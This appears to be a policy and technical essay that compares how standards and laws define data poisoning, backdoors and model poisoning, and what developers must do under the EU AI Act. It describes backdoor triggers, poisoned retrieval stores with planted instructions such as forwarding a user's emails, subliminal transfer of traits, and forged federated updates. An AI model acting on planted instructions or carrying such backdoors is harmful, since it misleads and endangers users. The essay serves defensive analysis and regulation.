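A developer who has to protect a system against data poisoning needs to know which attacks the term covers, but the official definitions disagree. For example, planting a false document in the database a chatbot searches is data poisoning under a draft European standard but prompt injection under the US taxonomy.

### Six texts

ISO/IEC TR 24028, from 2020, is the oldest of the six texts, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reproduces it unchanged. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, also from 2020, explains the term briefly in its checklist and at more length in its glossary. The group's members supported the list's broad direction but did not necessarily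 agree with every statement in it.

The EU's AI Act does not define data poisoning separately. Article 15(5) refers to attacks that try to manipulate the training data set and adds "data poisoning" in brackets. To support that article, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard, prEN 18282. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, repeats the Act's wording in its scope but also gives a broader definition. The other two texts are the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues and a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025).

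| Text | Who attacks | What the attacker changes | Aim or effect | Backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24028, clause 8.2.2 | Attackers, deliberately | Training data | Aim: to manipulate a predictive model's results | Not mentioned |
| ALTAI, checklist | Not stated | Training data | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| ALTAI, glossary | An "adversarial actor" | Training set, by adding bad data | Effect: the system learns something it should not | Another kind of data poisoning |
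| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Unauthorised third parties, in the article's general duty | Training data set | Aim: to manipulate the data set | Not mentioned |
| NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues | An adversary | Part of the training data, by adding or altering examples | None required | A separate entry, "backdoor poisoning attack" |
| prEN 18282, definition 3.2.12 | An attacker | Data used in training, inference or retrieval | Effect: a change in the system's behaviour | Named under model poisoning |
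| ETSI TS 104 050 | An "actor" | Data, the model or both | Aim: to make the model fail to operate as intended | One of the attacker's possible aims |

ETSI's specification doesn't include either term in its list of definitions, so its row in the table combines two other passages. One classifies data poisoning as a form of information corruption, with a note that it is hard to identify clearly. The other sorts attacks by whether they make a model do, learn or reveal the wrong things, and puts poisoning under "learn".

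ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), is the obvious place to look for a common definition. It groups its terms under seven headings, including data, machine learning and trustworthiness, but no heading in the standard mentions poisoning or backdoors. CEN-CENELEC took its definitions of "machine learning" and "inference" from ISO/IEC 22989 but used a different source for data poisoning. This may mean that ISO/IEC 22989 has no suitable entry, or only that the drafters preferred a security standard.

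### Backdoors in the definitions

In the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, clause 8.2.2 of ISO/IEC TR 24028 says that poisoning aims to make a server train a bad model that cannot detect malicious attacks. This describes the poisoning of a security tool, such as the detectors that Vassilev and colleagues describe in industrial plants. These detectors often retrain on data from normal operation because sensor readings drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining so that the detector later misses a real attack. Clause 8.2.2 doesn't mention backdoors, and the clause before it lists "hardware backdoors" only as an ordinary IT threat.

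The description fits other systems less well. Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network had no attacks to detect, and its average accuracy was close to that of a clean network. The words "predictive model" are also too narrow today, because Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive and generative AI as separate classes. An agent's command to upload its user's credentials is hard to call a prediction, although the term could be stretched to cover language models because they predict the next token.

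The same standard contrasts poisoning, which results in a malfunctioning system, with adversarial attacks, which abuse a benign one. A backdoored model fits neither description neatly, because it works normally until someone uses the trigger.

ALTAI's glossary covers backdoors, but its description of them is contradictory. The High-Level Expert Group on AI writes that attacks that insert a backdoor "do not aim to change the behavior of the AI system". The same sentence ends with the attacker using the backdoor to make the system do what he wants, which is a change in behaviour.

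The first claim makes sense if "behavior" means behaviour on ordinary inputs. It then matches the stealth condition, which requires a backdoored model to nearly always give the same output as a clean one when the trigger is absent. The claim is about the attacker's aim, so accidental side effects, such as the lower accuracy on clean speed-limit signs in Gu and colleagues' experiment, don't refute it.

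Even on this reading, the glossary omits targeted poisoning, because it covers only attacks that reduce accuracy and attacks that insert a backdoor. For example, a luggage scanner poisoned to clear one particular bag loses almost no accuracy and responds to no trigger.

The glossary also calls the backdoor "a data" that the model's designer is not aware of. The "blue harvest" spam filter contains three things that this might mean:

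| Candidate | Is it data? | Does the attacker use it after training? | What happens if the developer deletes it from the training set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 poisoned emails | Yes | No | The trained filter keeps its backdoor |
| The phrase "blue harvest" | Yes, as part of an input | Yes | The trained filter keeps its backdoor |
| The learned response to the phrase | No, it is in the weight $v$ | Yes | It was never there |

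Researchers would call only the learned response a backdoor. A developer who takes "a data" literally might delete the 100 emails and keep using the trained filter, which would still let the attacker's spam through.

The phrase about the designer is also too narrow. It fits the BadNets customer, who designs a network that an outside company trains. But a designer who plants a backdoor in his own model knows about it, and his users face the same danger.

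The glossary by Vassilev and colleagues better separates changes to a model from changes to its input. It defines a backdoor pattern as a change to an input that triggers behaviour the attacker specified, and a backdoor poisoning attack as what makes the model respond to that pattern. But its entry for "trojan" confuses the two again, because it defines a trojan as a malicious modification of the model and then allows the word to be used interchangeably with "backdoor pattern".

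The taxonomy also doesn't clearly separate backdoors from targeted poisoning in language models. Its glossary defines targeted poisoning as changing the prediction on a small number of chosen samples, but its example for language models is poor output whenever a query contains a particular trigger word or phrase, which fits its own definition of a backdoor. The overlap is hard to avoid because a company's name can be both the topic an attacker wants to influence and the word that activates the response. The glossary's "small number" also excludes attacks on a whole subpopulation, such as all customers of a certain age, although the taxonomy discusses them under targeted poisoning.

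### What the attacker changes

Two formulas show where the definitions part ways:

$$w=A(D,\,w_0,\,r)\qquad\qquad \text{output}=f_w(x,\,S)$$

The formula on the left describes how the training program $A$ takes the training data $D$, the starting parameters $w_0$ and random choices $r$, such as the order of the examples, and produces the finished parameters $w$. The starting parameters may come from a model someone else trained. The formula on the right describes use, when the model applies $w$ to an input $x$ and to any stored documents $S$ the system looks up. The table lists the terms three of the texts use for tampering with each item.

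| What the attacker changes | AI Act, Article 15(5) | NIST taxonomy | prEN 18282, definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data $D$ | Data poisoning | Data poisoning | Data poisoning |
| Starting parameters $w_0$ from a supplier | Model poisoning | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |
| Training program $A$ or random choices $r$ | Not named | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |
| Finished parameters $w$ | Not named | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |
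| Stored documents $S$ | Not named | Indirect prompt injection | Data poisoning |
| Input $x$, altered to cause an error | Adversarial example | Adversarial example | Adversarial example and, read literally, data poisoning |

All three texts agree on the first two rows and differ only on later ones. CEN-CENELEC adopts the Act's definition of training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and specifies in a note that this includes fine-tuning data. Most of the experiments described so far, from the 2008 spam filter to the 250 poisoned documents, therefore count as data poisoning under all three texts.

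### A poisoned retrieval store

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the user's question. An attacker might add a document with a false telephone number for a bank, and the model then gives that number to customers. In the formulas, this changes $S$ but not $w$. Vassilev and colleagues cite PoisonedRAG, an attack that uses this method to produce the attacker's chosen answers to chosen questions, and Phantom, in which a single document can serve several aims.

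They class both as indirect prompt injection because the attacker controls a resource that the model reads during use. That places the attack at the right stage, but the name is a little odd for a document that contains a false number and no instruction. The CEN-CENELEC draft defines indirect prompt injection more narrowly, as embedding instructions in data that the system later processes. Under this definition, a planted document with an instruction to forward a user's emails is both indirect prompt injection and data poisoning, while one with only a false telephone number is just data poisoning.

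The CEN-CENELEC draft takes its definition of data poisoning from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on threats to AI systems. CEN-CENELEC lists two changes to that definition, and neither concerns retrieval, so the wording about retrieval seems to come from the ISO/IEC draft. The published version of ISO/IEC 27090 may be worded differently.

There are reasons to group the two attacks together. The user sees the same wrong answer either way, and one planted web page can reach a chatbot through both its training set and search. An outsider may be unable to tell which route the page took, as the dispute over the Pravda network showed.

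But deleting the false document from the store ends the attack, provided no copies remain, whereas deleting a poisoned example after training leaves $w$ unchanged. ETSI notes that undoing the effect of malicious data points is extremely difficult without significant retraining. One document in a store may also be enough for an attack, far fewer than Souly and colleagues needed in a training set. A report that "a single document can poison a language model" would therefore be true under the draft's definition but would mislead anyone who thought it referred to training.

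The draft's definition also covers data used during inference, when the model is in operation. Its entry for inference data includes user inputs and sensor data. A camera's picture of a stop sign with a misleading sticker is sensor data, so the definition, read literally, would include an ordinary adversarial example as data poisoning. This conflicts with the draft's other name for data poisoning, "causative attack", which researchers introduced for attacks that influence what a model learns.

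A note to the definition causes another difficulty because it refers to ISO/IEC 19761, a standard for measuring the size of software. That standard defines "data manipulation" as any processing of data except moving it into, out of or between parts of a program. Adding a new file to a training set counts as moving data in this sense, so if the note governed the definition, the definition would exclude the most common attack, in which the attacker only adds examples. The note only offers another name, so it probably doesn't have that effect, but it doesn't clarify the definition either.

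None of the definitions clearly covers data that developers use to check a model. Like the Act, the draft separates training data from validation data, which developers use to tune settings such as the step size, and testing data, which they use for an independent evaluation. An intruder could make a developer choose bad settings by corrupting the validation data, or get a faulty model approved by removing difficult cases from the testing data. The phrase "data used to train the model" might cover validation data but not testing data. The omission matters because many defences assume that the developer has some trustworthy data.

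### Tampered weights and the line between data and model

Researchers put false medical facts into a language model by altering its weights, which is model poisoning in the usual sense. But their attack doesn't fit the Act's wording, which refers to pre-trained components *used in training*.

If an attacker replaces the finished model on a hospital's server with an altered copy, and no training follows, the altered weights are not a component used in training. They would be if a company downloaded the same file and fine-tuned it. The article's general duty still protects the hospital, because it covers attempts to alter a system's outputs, but the article doesn't name this kind of attack.

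The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has a similar problem. Its glossary places all poisoning in the training stage, but its section on model poisoning describes attacks that directly modify a trained model. CEN-CENELEC avoids this problem with an open list of what an attacker manipulates, "for instance" parameters, architectures, training processes or pre-trained components.

The broader list also covers attacks that change neither the data nor the weights directly. For example, the NIST taxonomy includes an attack on dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. An attacker who controls only these random choices, $r$ in the formula, can lower the finished model's accuracy on classes he selects.

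A note in the draft adds that model poisoning "introduces hidden behaviour, backdoors, or degraded performance". The definition of data poisoning doesn't mention backdoors, although its reference to the system's behaviour is broad enough to include them. The draft lists measures against data poisoning and model poisoning in separate clauses, so a developer who looks up backdoors under model poisoning might inspect every downloaded component but neglect the training data, where Chen and colleagues put their sunglasses trigger and Souly and colleagues put their trigger word.

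Another note distinguishes model poisoning by its effect on the integrity of the model itself "rather than only the data supplied to it". This test is unreliable because successful data poisoning also changes the model. A more useful test is whether the attacker directly changes the examples or something else that determines the parameters.

Even this test depends on whose training set we consider. Suppose an attacker poisons one company's data, and a second company fine-tunes the resulting model. The attack is data poisoning for the first company, because it changed $D$, but model poisoning for the second, because the poison arrives in $w_0$. The second company therefore won't find the poison by searching its own training data.

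TrojNN also uses poisoned data to attack a model, in this case a network that has already been trained. The attacker derives a trigger from the network's parameters, adds it to his own data and retrains the network on that data. Vassilev and colleagues class this as model poisoning, which makes sense from the victim's side, because the victim's training set never contained a poisoned example and the victim receives an altered network.

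Data poisoning and model poisoning are hardest to tell apart from outside in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send only the parameter changes, called updates, to a central server. A malicious participant can poison their data and then train as instructed, or skip both steps and make up the update. The server receives a list of numbers in either case. Vassilev and colleagues treat malicious updates as model poisoning.

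The difference affects how much damage one participant can do. In the spam filter, the gradient on the trigger weight $v$ never exceeds 1 in size, whatever email the attacker writes. With a step size of 0.1, one step of honest training on poisoned emails can raise $v$ by at most 0.1. A participant who writes the update himself can report an increase of 10. If the server averages ten participants and the other nine report no change, $v$ rises by 1. A server could prevent this by limiting the size of each update, but that would do little against a participant who poisons his data and sends updates of normal size.

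### An attempt that fails

Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250. A real attacker would have acted the same way both times, but whether the first attempt counts as data poisoning depends on the definition.

The attempt counts as data poisoning under the Act, which refers to attacks *trying* to manipulate the data set, and under Vassilev and colleagues' definition, which requires only that the adversary control part of the training data. Their definition of a backdoor poisoning attack also requires that the attack cause the model to perform the chosen behaviour. The 100 documents did not do this, so they are data poisoning but not a backdoor poisoning attack. The attempt does not count at all under ALTAI's glossary, which requires the attacker to make the system learn something it should not.

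Clause 8.2.2 of ISO/IEC TR 24028 describes the attacker's aims, while the clause before it describes data poisoning as resulting in a malfunctioning system.

One of the two changes that CEN-CENELEC's draft makes to the earlier text complicates the question. In the draft of ISO/IEC 27090, the attacker manipulates data "to affect" the system's behaviour. CEN-CENELEC changed this statement of purpose to "affecting", which describes a result. The drafters may only have wanted to improve a clumsy sentence, but the change has two possible consequences.

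The new wording, read strictly, excludes the 100 documents because they did not affect the model. But the draft defines an attack as an attempt, so under this reading an attempt would count as a data poisoning attack only if it succeeded.

The new wording could also cover people who weren't thinking about AI. Suppose a vandal writes a false date of birth into a Wikipedia article as a joke, and a model later learns it. He falls outside the original wording because he did not act to affect any AI system. But he did manipulate data that was later used in training, and this affected the model. The draft's definition of an attack requires an attempt to alter or misuse an asset but doesn't specify whose, so whether he attacked anything depends on how one reads it.

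A definition based on results is also difficult to apply. A developer who finds 100 suspicious documents but doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether they worked, and would have to decide what to do about them before knowing whether they met the definition. The attempt is the more useful criterion for preventing attacks, while the result matters more for measuring harm.

### Who counts as an attacker

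The Act's general duty concerns "unauthorised third parties", but an employee who poisons his company's training set is not normally a third party to his employer. One could argue that he becomes one when he acts outside his authority, but the text is unclear. CEN-CENELEC's draft also refers to third parties when it defines cybersecurity for AI systems. Its definition of an attack doesn't mention them, so an insider can commit data poisoning under that definition even if the general duty is mainly about outsiders. The question doesn't arise in the NIST taxonomy, which classifies attackers by what they can change and what they know, regardless of employer.

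Artists who alter their own pictures raise a different problem. Nightshade, a program from researchers at the University of Chicago, makes small changes to a picture's pixels. A person still sees a dog, for example, but an image generator trained on enough of these pictures learns to associate the word "dog" with something else, such as a cat. The method resembles feature collision. Nightshade is meant to make it costly for developers to train on artists' work without permission.

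The artist's act meets the definitions of data poisoning in ISO/IEC TR 24028 and the NIST taxonomy, because she deliberately changes data that she expects someone to train on, to make the model worse. Neither definition requires trespass, so the act qualifies even though she has every right to alter her picture and never enters the developer's systems, and the developer's own program puts the picture into the training set.

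The answer is less clear under the Act. The artist is a third party without permission to alter the model's outputs, but the developer may not have had permission to use her picture. The draft's definition of cybersecurity refers to *malicious* third parties, and she would say she is defending herself. Developers would find it hard to apply a definition that depends on malice, because an altered picture looks the same whatever its author intended. A purely technical definition would count Nightshade as data poisoning without implying that the artist has done anything wrong.

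Openly published propaganda is harder to classify because nobody has hidden or altered anything. A government that publishes slanted articles so that models will repeat them is deliberately influencing training data to manipulate a model's output, as clause 8.2.2 describes. If it publishes the same articles to persuade human readers, it is not attacking an AI system, even if a model later learns from them. The articles could be identical in both cases, so their text doesn't reveal the government's purpose. Evidence about the publisher, such as websites with many articles and few human visitors, might reveal it but is rarely conclusive.

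ALTAI's reference to "bad data" doesn't resolve the problem, because propaganda can consist of accurate reports that leave out everything unfavourable to the publisher, and each article might pass a fact-check. ETSI comes closer, noting that poisoned data may give a system a bias that the original data did not have. Propaganda could have that effect, but ETSI still assumes that someone introduced the data deliberately.

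An annotator who labels a stop sign "speed limit" by mistake is not poisoning the data under any of the six texts, because there is no attacker. The Bureau of Indian Standards covers this kind of problem under bias, which it says can arise from simple technical errors and affect labels. ALTAI likewise has a separate question about training data quality.

A single wrong label does the same harm in training whether it was an honest mistake or an attack. Over many examples, an attacker can do more harm by choosing the most damaging ones, while honest mistakes are usually scattered or follow some common confusion. This is why Kearns and Li's bound for malicious errors is strict.

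A developer who finds 50 mislabelled stop signs may not know which explanation is right. The draft's definition of a cybersecurity *incident* doesn't require an attacker. It covers events that could compromise the integrity of a system or its assets, and the draft defines integrity as accuracy and completeness. The developer could therefore record the wrong labels as an incident without first deciding whether anyone put them there on purpose.

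### Harmless-looking data that passes on a trait

Most of the definitions assume that something is wrong with the poisoned data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on this assumption with experiments on what they call subliminal learning. They gave a language model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to like owls, even though the filtered data contained no mention of them. The effect occurred only when both models started from the same or a closely related base model.

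An attacker could try to use this by giving a model a harmful trait, having it write harmless-looking text or numbers, and offering the results as training data. Vassilev and colleagues' definition would cover this attack, because the attacker controls part of the training data by adding examples. The definition doesn't require the examples to be false or unusual.

The other definitions fit this case less well. ALTAI requires "bad data", but no single sequence of numbers is bad. ETSI classes data poisoning as information corruption, but the attacker hasn't corrupted any existing information. CEN-CENELEC's definition requires the attacker to manipulate data, and it isn't obvious that choosing which model writes the data counts. The Act's wording works slightly better, since adding examples to a training set can change the set even when every example is sound.

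ISO/IEC TR 24028's advice to filter out anomalous data would help little here, because the examples may contain nothing a reader would find anomalous. They could also be harmless to a developer who trains a different base model on them. Whether they are poison therefore depends partly on which model is trained on them, and none of the definitions takes that into account.

The same thing can happen without an attacker. A company might use one of its own models to write training data for the next, unaware that the older model has an unwanted trait. The new model could then acquire the trait from data that had passed every check. Because no one attacked the company, this would not count as data poisoning under any of the six texts.

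## What laws and standards require of developers

Most documents that define data poisoning don't require anyone to guard against it. The EU's AI Act does, but its main requirement to do so won't apply before December 2027, and the standard meant to detail that requirement was still a draft in October 2026.

### From binding law to checklists

A company doesn't have to follow harmonised standards, but if it does, it gets a presumption of conformity with the law. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) explains that under that act, another EU law, this presumption means the regulator treats the product as lawful unless someone shows otherwise.

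| Document | Force | Whom it addresses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Binding | Providers of high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Providers of the largest general-purpose models | Has applied since August 2025 |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary, no presumption | Providers of general-purpose models | In use |
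| prEN 18282 | Voluntary, could give a presumption | Providers of high-risk systems | Draft |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary, no presumption under the AI Act | Vendors, integrators and operators | Published |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Published on 14 October 2026 |
| NIST taxonomy | Guidance | Anyone | Published in 2025 |
| ALTAI | Self-assessment | Developers and users of AI | Published in 2020 |

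Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks on the training data and on pre-trained components. The article doesn't specify a maximum poisoning rate, a minimum detection rate or a method.

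Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Providers must assess and reduce those risks and give the model adequate cybersecurity protection. The article doesn't mention data poisoning, so providers have to judge whether poisoned data could create a systemic risk.

The Code of Practice describes how providers can meet these duties. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the Code's Commitment 8, under which a provider must make specific people responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and giving assurance about risk. The provider must also give them enough staff, money, information and computing power. This could help a provider react faster to a report of poisoned data, but the provider could do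 all of it and still train on poisoned text. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission presents the Code as comparable to harmonised standards, although following the Code can't give providers the same presumption of conformity.

ETSI's EN 304 223 addresses the subject more directly. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) lists data poisoning among the risks behind the standard, which sets out 13 principles covering a system's life from design to retirement. The standard applies to deep neural networks intended for real use, and the catalogue entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) states that it excludes academics who build systems only for research. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* describes the requirements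 as minimum measures. It also reports that a companion document on assessing compliance was still in development, and without such a document two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same developer.

ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), informs organisations about threats to AI systems and ways to detect and mitigate them. ISO presents it as an addition to its general security standards, ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002. ISO27001security, a website that comments on these standards, observes that the new one concentrates on detecting threats. This focus might obscure the value of passive controls, which operate all the time and, in the site's view, can help against undetected attacks when active responses generally cannot.

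Like ISO/IEC 27090, the NIST taxonomy is not legally binding. ALTAI includes a question about whether developers have considered data poisoning, but nobody else has to check their answers.

### When the high-risk duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

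Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that late standards were one reason for the delay, but that lawmakers chose fixed dates. The duties will therefore begin even if the standards are not ready.

A system on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although a separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities. This may leave a gap for poisoning. Retraining an old system on new data changes its parameters and could add a backdoor, but the developer might argue that the design is the same.

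### How a draft becomes a harmonised standard

CEN and CENELEC draft a standard at the Commission's request and send it to their national members for comment, a stage called the enquiry. After they publish the finished standard, the Commission checks it against the Act. If it passes, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity takes effect. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses.

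So far, only one AI Act standard has completed this process. EN 18286, on quality management, did so on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory*. It gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026), so a company that follows it gains no such presumption for data poisoning, which comes under Article 15.

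CEN-CENELEC opened the enquiry on prEN 18282 on 7 May 2026, and the German comment period ended on 15 July. The draft had not become a harmonised standard by October, when European Parliament Research described all the AI Act standards except EN 18286 as still under development. Its catalogue entry lists 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. The standards bodies had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the whole set of AI Act standards.

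EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry to the Official Journal. At that pace, prEN 18282 would reach the Journal in spring 2027, about seven months before the first high-risk duties apply. This forecast is weak because it rests on a single earlier case.

CEN and CENELEC have also shortened their procedure. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they can publish a standard after a positive enquiry without a formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. If they do this with prEN 18282, the first edition could keep the problems in its definition of data poisoning even if members pointed them out.

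According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

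### What prEN 18282 asks for

Under the draft, a provider identifies the system's assets, vulnerabilities and threats, assesses the risks, chooses measures, tests them and documents the work. Clause 10.1 covers data poisoning and has a heading for each of the five verbs in Article 15(5). CEN-CENELEC defines "detect" as identifying an actual or attempted attack, and "control" as limiting or managing the consequences over time.

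The "blue harvest" spam filter can illustrate all five. The examples in the table are not requirements of the draft.

| Verb | Possible measure for the spam filter |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Accept training emails only from known accounts |
| Detect | Look for phrases common in emails that read like spam but carry the label "legitimate" |
| Respond | Switch back to an earlier version of the filter |
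| Resolve | Delete the 100 poisoned emails and retrain |
| Control | Quarantine every email with a program attached, whatever the filter's verdict |

The developer can switch back or delete the emails only after discovering the attack. Restricting the accounts and quarantining attachments can help even if the developer never discovers it.

Clause 11.4 calls for "poisoning resistance testing". A developer might add poisoned examples to a copy of the training set and count how many get past the defences. The result depends heavily on who designs the poison. The filters that Koh and colleagues studied would have passed a test with ready-made poison but failed one with poison designed to evade them. The draft has a separate subclause on what the tester should assume the attacker knows for adversarial examples, but no such heading under poisoning resistance testing, where the assumption matters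 just as much.

Clause 12 covers documentation requirements, with headings for the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks; the measures and tests; and the instructions for use.

The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal, but its introduction states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the measures don't guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique isn't "reasonably attainable", the provider can use another if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation.

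This allowance is realistic, given how unreliable detection is, but it gives providers a lot of discretion. A company could reasonably argue that training 500 separate language models and combining their votes is impractical, but it couldn't credibly say the same about comparing a downloaded file with its published hash, which takes almost no effort. The allowance works only if the people who read the documentation can judge whether such arguments are sound.

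The draft leaves ordinary IT security to other standards. That security includes much of the protection against intruders and employees who can write to the finished dataset.

### A triage system built on an open model

Suppose a company downloads an open language model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tunes it to grade emergency patients by urgency. Its training set contains 40,000 old triage notes from two hospitals, each with a nurse's grade, and 5,000 notes from a data supplier. A private clinic wants its own patients to be seen first and bribes an employee of the supplier. He adds 100 notes about minor complaints, a poisoning rate of 0.22%, and gives each one the phrase "referred by Northgate Clinic" and the grade "urgent".

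Annex III includes emergency patient triage, so the high-risk duties would apply from 2 December 2027. If the software is also a medical device, the company might hope that the later date applies, but planning for the earlier one would be safer.

The company is the provider because it sells the system under its own name, and a hospital that uses the system is a deployer. A hospital that fine-tuned the model itself and put it into service under its own name would be the provider and have the provider's duties.

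When a company builds a high-risk AI system on an open model, Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act makes it responsible for guarding against attacks on both its own training data and the open model. However, the company usually can't see the web text the open model was trained on. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary won't reveal 250 poisoned documents among billions.

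Article 55 probably doesn't apply to the open model's developer. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so with 15 trillion tokens the total is

$$6\times(8\times10^{9})\times(1.5\times10^{13})\approx 7\times10^{23}$$

or about a fourteenth of the threshold. The developer who has the web text therefore has no duty under either article to search it for poison, while the company that has the duty doesn't have the text.

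The table shows who is in a position to check each kind of data.

| Data | Who can check it | Useful check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text behind the open model | The model's developer | Compare downloads with published hashes | Pages that contained poison from the start |
| The downloaded model | The company | Compare its hash with the developer's, then run a backdoor scanner | A backdoor already in the original that the scanner can't find |
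| Hospital notes | The hospitals and the company | Compare them with the patient records | False grades in the records themselves |
| The supplier's notes | The supplier and the company | Trace each note to a real patient | Notes that privacy rules make untraceable |
| Staff corrections used for retraining | The hospital and the company | Record who made each correction | A trusted employee who abuses his access |

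The company might ask a second nurse to regrade 500 notes picked at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the 100 poisoned notes is $(1-100/45{,}000)^{500}$, or about 33%. Even if it contains one, that note is easy to overlook, because honest nurses might disagree on 10% of notes, or about 50 in the sample.

Searching for phrases that appear with unexpectedly high grades would be better. This would probably flag the clinic's name, but a clinic that treats heart patients might really send urgent cases. To find out, the company would need the supplier's help to trace the notes to actual patients.

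If someone had planted the backdoor in the open model instead, the company's own data might not contain the phrase, and nobody in the chain could rule the backdoor out. The model's developer has the web text but doesn't know which phrase to look for. The company can scan the model, but a scan that finds nothing doesn't prove there is no backdoor. The hospital sees only the grades, which look normal until a patient arrives from the clinic.

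The company and the hospital can still limit the damage. A fixed rule outside the model could grade every patient with dangerously low blood oxygen as urgent, whatever the model's output. This is the kind of passive control ISO27001security refers to, and it would protect these patients from a backdoor that lowers grades, even if nobody found the backdoor. The rule wouldn't stop the clinic's patients from jumping the queue, because the backdoor raises their grades. The hospital could catch that by comparing each clinic's grades with how ill its patients turned out to be.

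### Whether process duties are enough

The documents mostly regulate what developers do, because nobody can reliably tell whether a model contains a backdoor. If a law banned backdoored models, inspectors couldn't enforce it until someone used the trigger, and honest developers couldn't be sure they were obeying it. But an inspector can check whether a company compared hashes and recorded changes to its data. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, similarly praises EN 18286 for turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified".

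Good records also make repair easier. If the police discover the bribe at the supplier, a company that recorded where each note came from can remove the supplier's 5,000 notes and retrain. Without those records, it would have to discard all 45,000 notes or risk keeping the poisoned ones.

The objection is that a company could take measures under all five headings of clause 10.1 and still sell a poisoned triage system. A presumption of conformity would make this worse, because an authority challenging the company would have to find the backdoor with the same unreliable tools. A well-hidden backdoor would therefore leave the company in a safer legal position than an obvious one. Article 15(5) adds to the difficulty because it requires both that the system be resilient and that the provider take appropriate measures, and a company with a backdoored model might have met the second requirement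 in full.

In some cases, lawmakers could require a guarantee like the one partition and vote provides. But that method made image classifiers much less accurate, and a similar loss of accuracy in a triage system would probably harm more patients than the clinic's attack.

Process duties are therefore the more sensible choice for now, but some are much more useful than others. Comparing hashes exposes a swapped file no matter how skilled the attacker is, while a filter catches only some kinds of poison. The hospital would learn little about how well the filter works from a certificate that the company did both. It would learn more from how many poisoned examples the company's tests included, how many got through, and whether the tester had tried to evade the filter. The hospital could ask for this information in its contract without waiting for the standard.
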